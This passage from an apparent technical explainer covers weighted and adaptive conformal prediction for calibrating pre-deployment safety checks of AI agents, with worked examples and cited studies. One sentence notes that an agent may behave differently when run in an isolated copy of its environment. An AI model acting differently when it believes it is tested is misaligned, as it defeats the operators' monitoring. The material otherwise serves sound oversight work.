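The software must choose the prompts at random and record the probability it used for each. If staff let through the prompts that look safest, the weights are wrong. The probability can vary between prompts, so the software can run more of the borderline ones, but it can't be zero for any kind of prompt the estimate is meant to cover. If a failure could do real harm, the operator can withhold the answer from the user or run the agent in an isolated copy of its environment. The main loss from the extra failures is then computing time, though an agent may behave differently in the copy.

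### Weighting past cases when the prompts change

*Weighted conformal prediction* handles a change in the mix of prompts. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each past case a weight *w*, which is how common its kind of prompt is now divided by how common it was in the past. Past case *i* then counts for

wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new)

and the remaining share, w_new/(w₁ + … + wₙ + w_new), goes to an infinite nonconformity score that stands for the new case. The threshold is the smallest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α. If all weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal threshold.

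Suppose an operator has 100 past cases, 80 easy and 20 hard, and half of new prompts are hard. Each easy case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each hard one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If every easy case has a lower nonconformity score than every hard one, the ordinary 90% threshold is the 11th-smallest hard score. It covers all easy prompts but only 11/21 of hard ones, so coverage on the new mix is 76%. The weighted threshold is the 17th-smallest hard score, which raises coverage to 90.5%.

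Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on measurements of aircraft-wing noise, resampled to create a shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary bands with a 90% target had 82.2% coverage and weighted ones 90.8%. Coverage varied more between splits with weighting, because a few heavy cases dominated. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)²/(w₁² + … + wₙ²)

The same method can calibrate a band on a log that includes randomly allowed runs. In the example with a 10% share, 800 runs have a weight of 1 and 20 have a weight of 10, so the 820 runs are about as informative as 357 equally weighted ones. Here the operator set the probabilities and so knows the weights exactly.

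*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that the guarantee needs accurate weights, which the operator usually has to estimate. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of prompt that never appears in the past cases. The method also assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the prompts change but each prompt's distribution of outcomes stays the same. A new version of the deployed model breaks this assumption even if users send the same prompts.

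Pournaderi's *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (September 2026) studies how coverage varies between calibration sets. The weighted threshold gave less than its target coverage for about half of them, as the ordinary threshold does without a shift. Pournaderi proves that raising the target by a calculated amount keeps coverage above the original target with a chosen confidence. The amount depends mainly on the average weight among the most heavily weighted new cases, and much less on the single largest weight.

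In one of Pournaderi's examples, a group makes up 0.05% of past cases and 1% of new ones, so its weight is about 21. With 2,000 calibration cases, the corrected bands for 95% coverage with 95% confidence were 19% wider than the uncorrected ones. They were 10% wider with 5,000 cases and 5% wider with 20,000. The simplest version of the formula needs roughly 700 cases to give a band narrower than the whole scale, compared with 59 when there is no shift.

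### Adjusting the band after each miss

*Adaptive conformal inference* makes no assumption about how the data change. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the permitted miss rate after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, αₜ is the rate used to set the band for run *t*, and errₜ is 1 if the run's score fell outside its band and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast αₜ changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next band. A covered run raises αₜ by 0.0005, so it takes nine covered runs to offset one miss.

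The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the band covers the whole scale, so the next run can't miss and αₜ has to rise. If it goes above 1, the band is empty and αₜ has to fall. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since αₜ can only move so far in total, the misses must nearly balance the covered runs. After *T* runs, if α₁ = α = 0.1, the observed miss rate differs from 10% by at most

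(0.9 + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.005, this is 18 percentage points after 1,000 runs and 1.8 points after 10,000. With γ = 0.05, it is 1.9 points after 1,000 runs, but the band's width fluctuates more. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method for safety analysis, notes that the guarantee holds only if the software doesn't clip αₜ. An operator who sets a minimum for αₜ to avoid very wide bands loses the guarantee.

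A method can meet its long-run coverage target and still miss many runs in a row. Suppose the deployed model changes overnight and every full run now falls outside any band based on the old nonconformity scores. With γ = 0.005, the band misses 23 runs in a row before αₜ drops below 0 and the band covers the whole scale. If it then covers the next 207 runs, its coverage over all 230 is exactly 90%. With γ = 0.05, the band misses only three runs before it covers the whole scale, but it still can't react until the first miss. If 50 runs start before the first outcome arrives, all 50 use the old band.

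If the operator never replaces the old scores, the method settles into a useless pattern. The band covers the whole scale for about nine runs, then becomes narrow enough to miss on the tenth. Coverage is still 90%, as guaranteed. The method also needs an outcome for every run, so it cannot update on halted prompts.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005 and a 90% target. Its coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by about as much as chance alone would cause, while a fixed method failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. A two-year average can still hide a week of poor coverage. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds over shorter periods and doesn't require the user to know the size of the shift, but its bounds also apply to averages.

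*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, applies the method to hourly score forecasts for 50 AI agents. After a release of the coding agent Windsurf, the adaptive intervals widened by 35% within six hours, then narrowed again over 48 hours. Fixed-width intervals lost coverage during that time. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were only 8% wider than ordinary conformal ones.

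This result shows that the method reacts, but it doesn't show that the method would keep a preflight safe. The scores combine benchmark results with popularity, online sentiment and developer activity, so they don't measure how often an agent fails. Gao and colleagues plot only one release and don't report how many forecasts missed before the intervals widened. Their scores also arrive hourly, so an operator who learns one outcome a day would need six days to make as many updates as their system makes in six hours.

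Before releasing a planned update, the operator can run the new model on a random sample of recent prompts to get a new calibration set, without waiting for misses. If a supplier might change the model without notice, the operator can rerun a fixed set of prompts every day and send all requests for thorough checking when the results shift.
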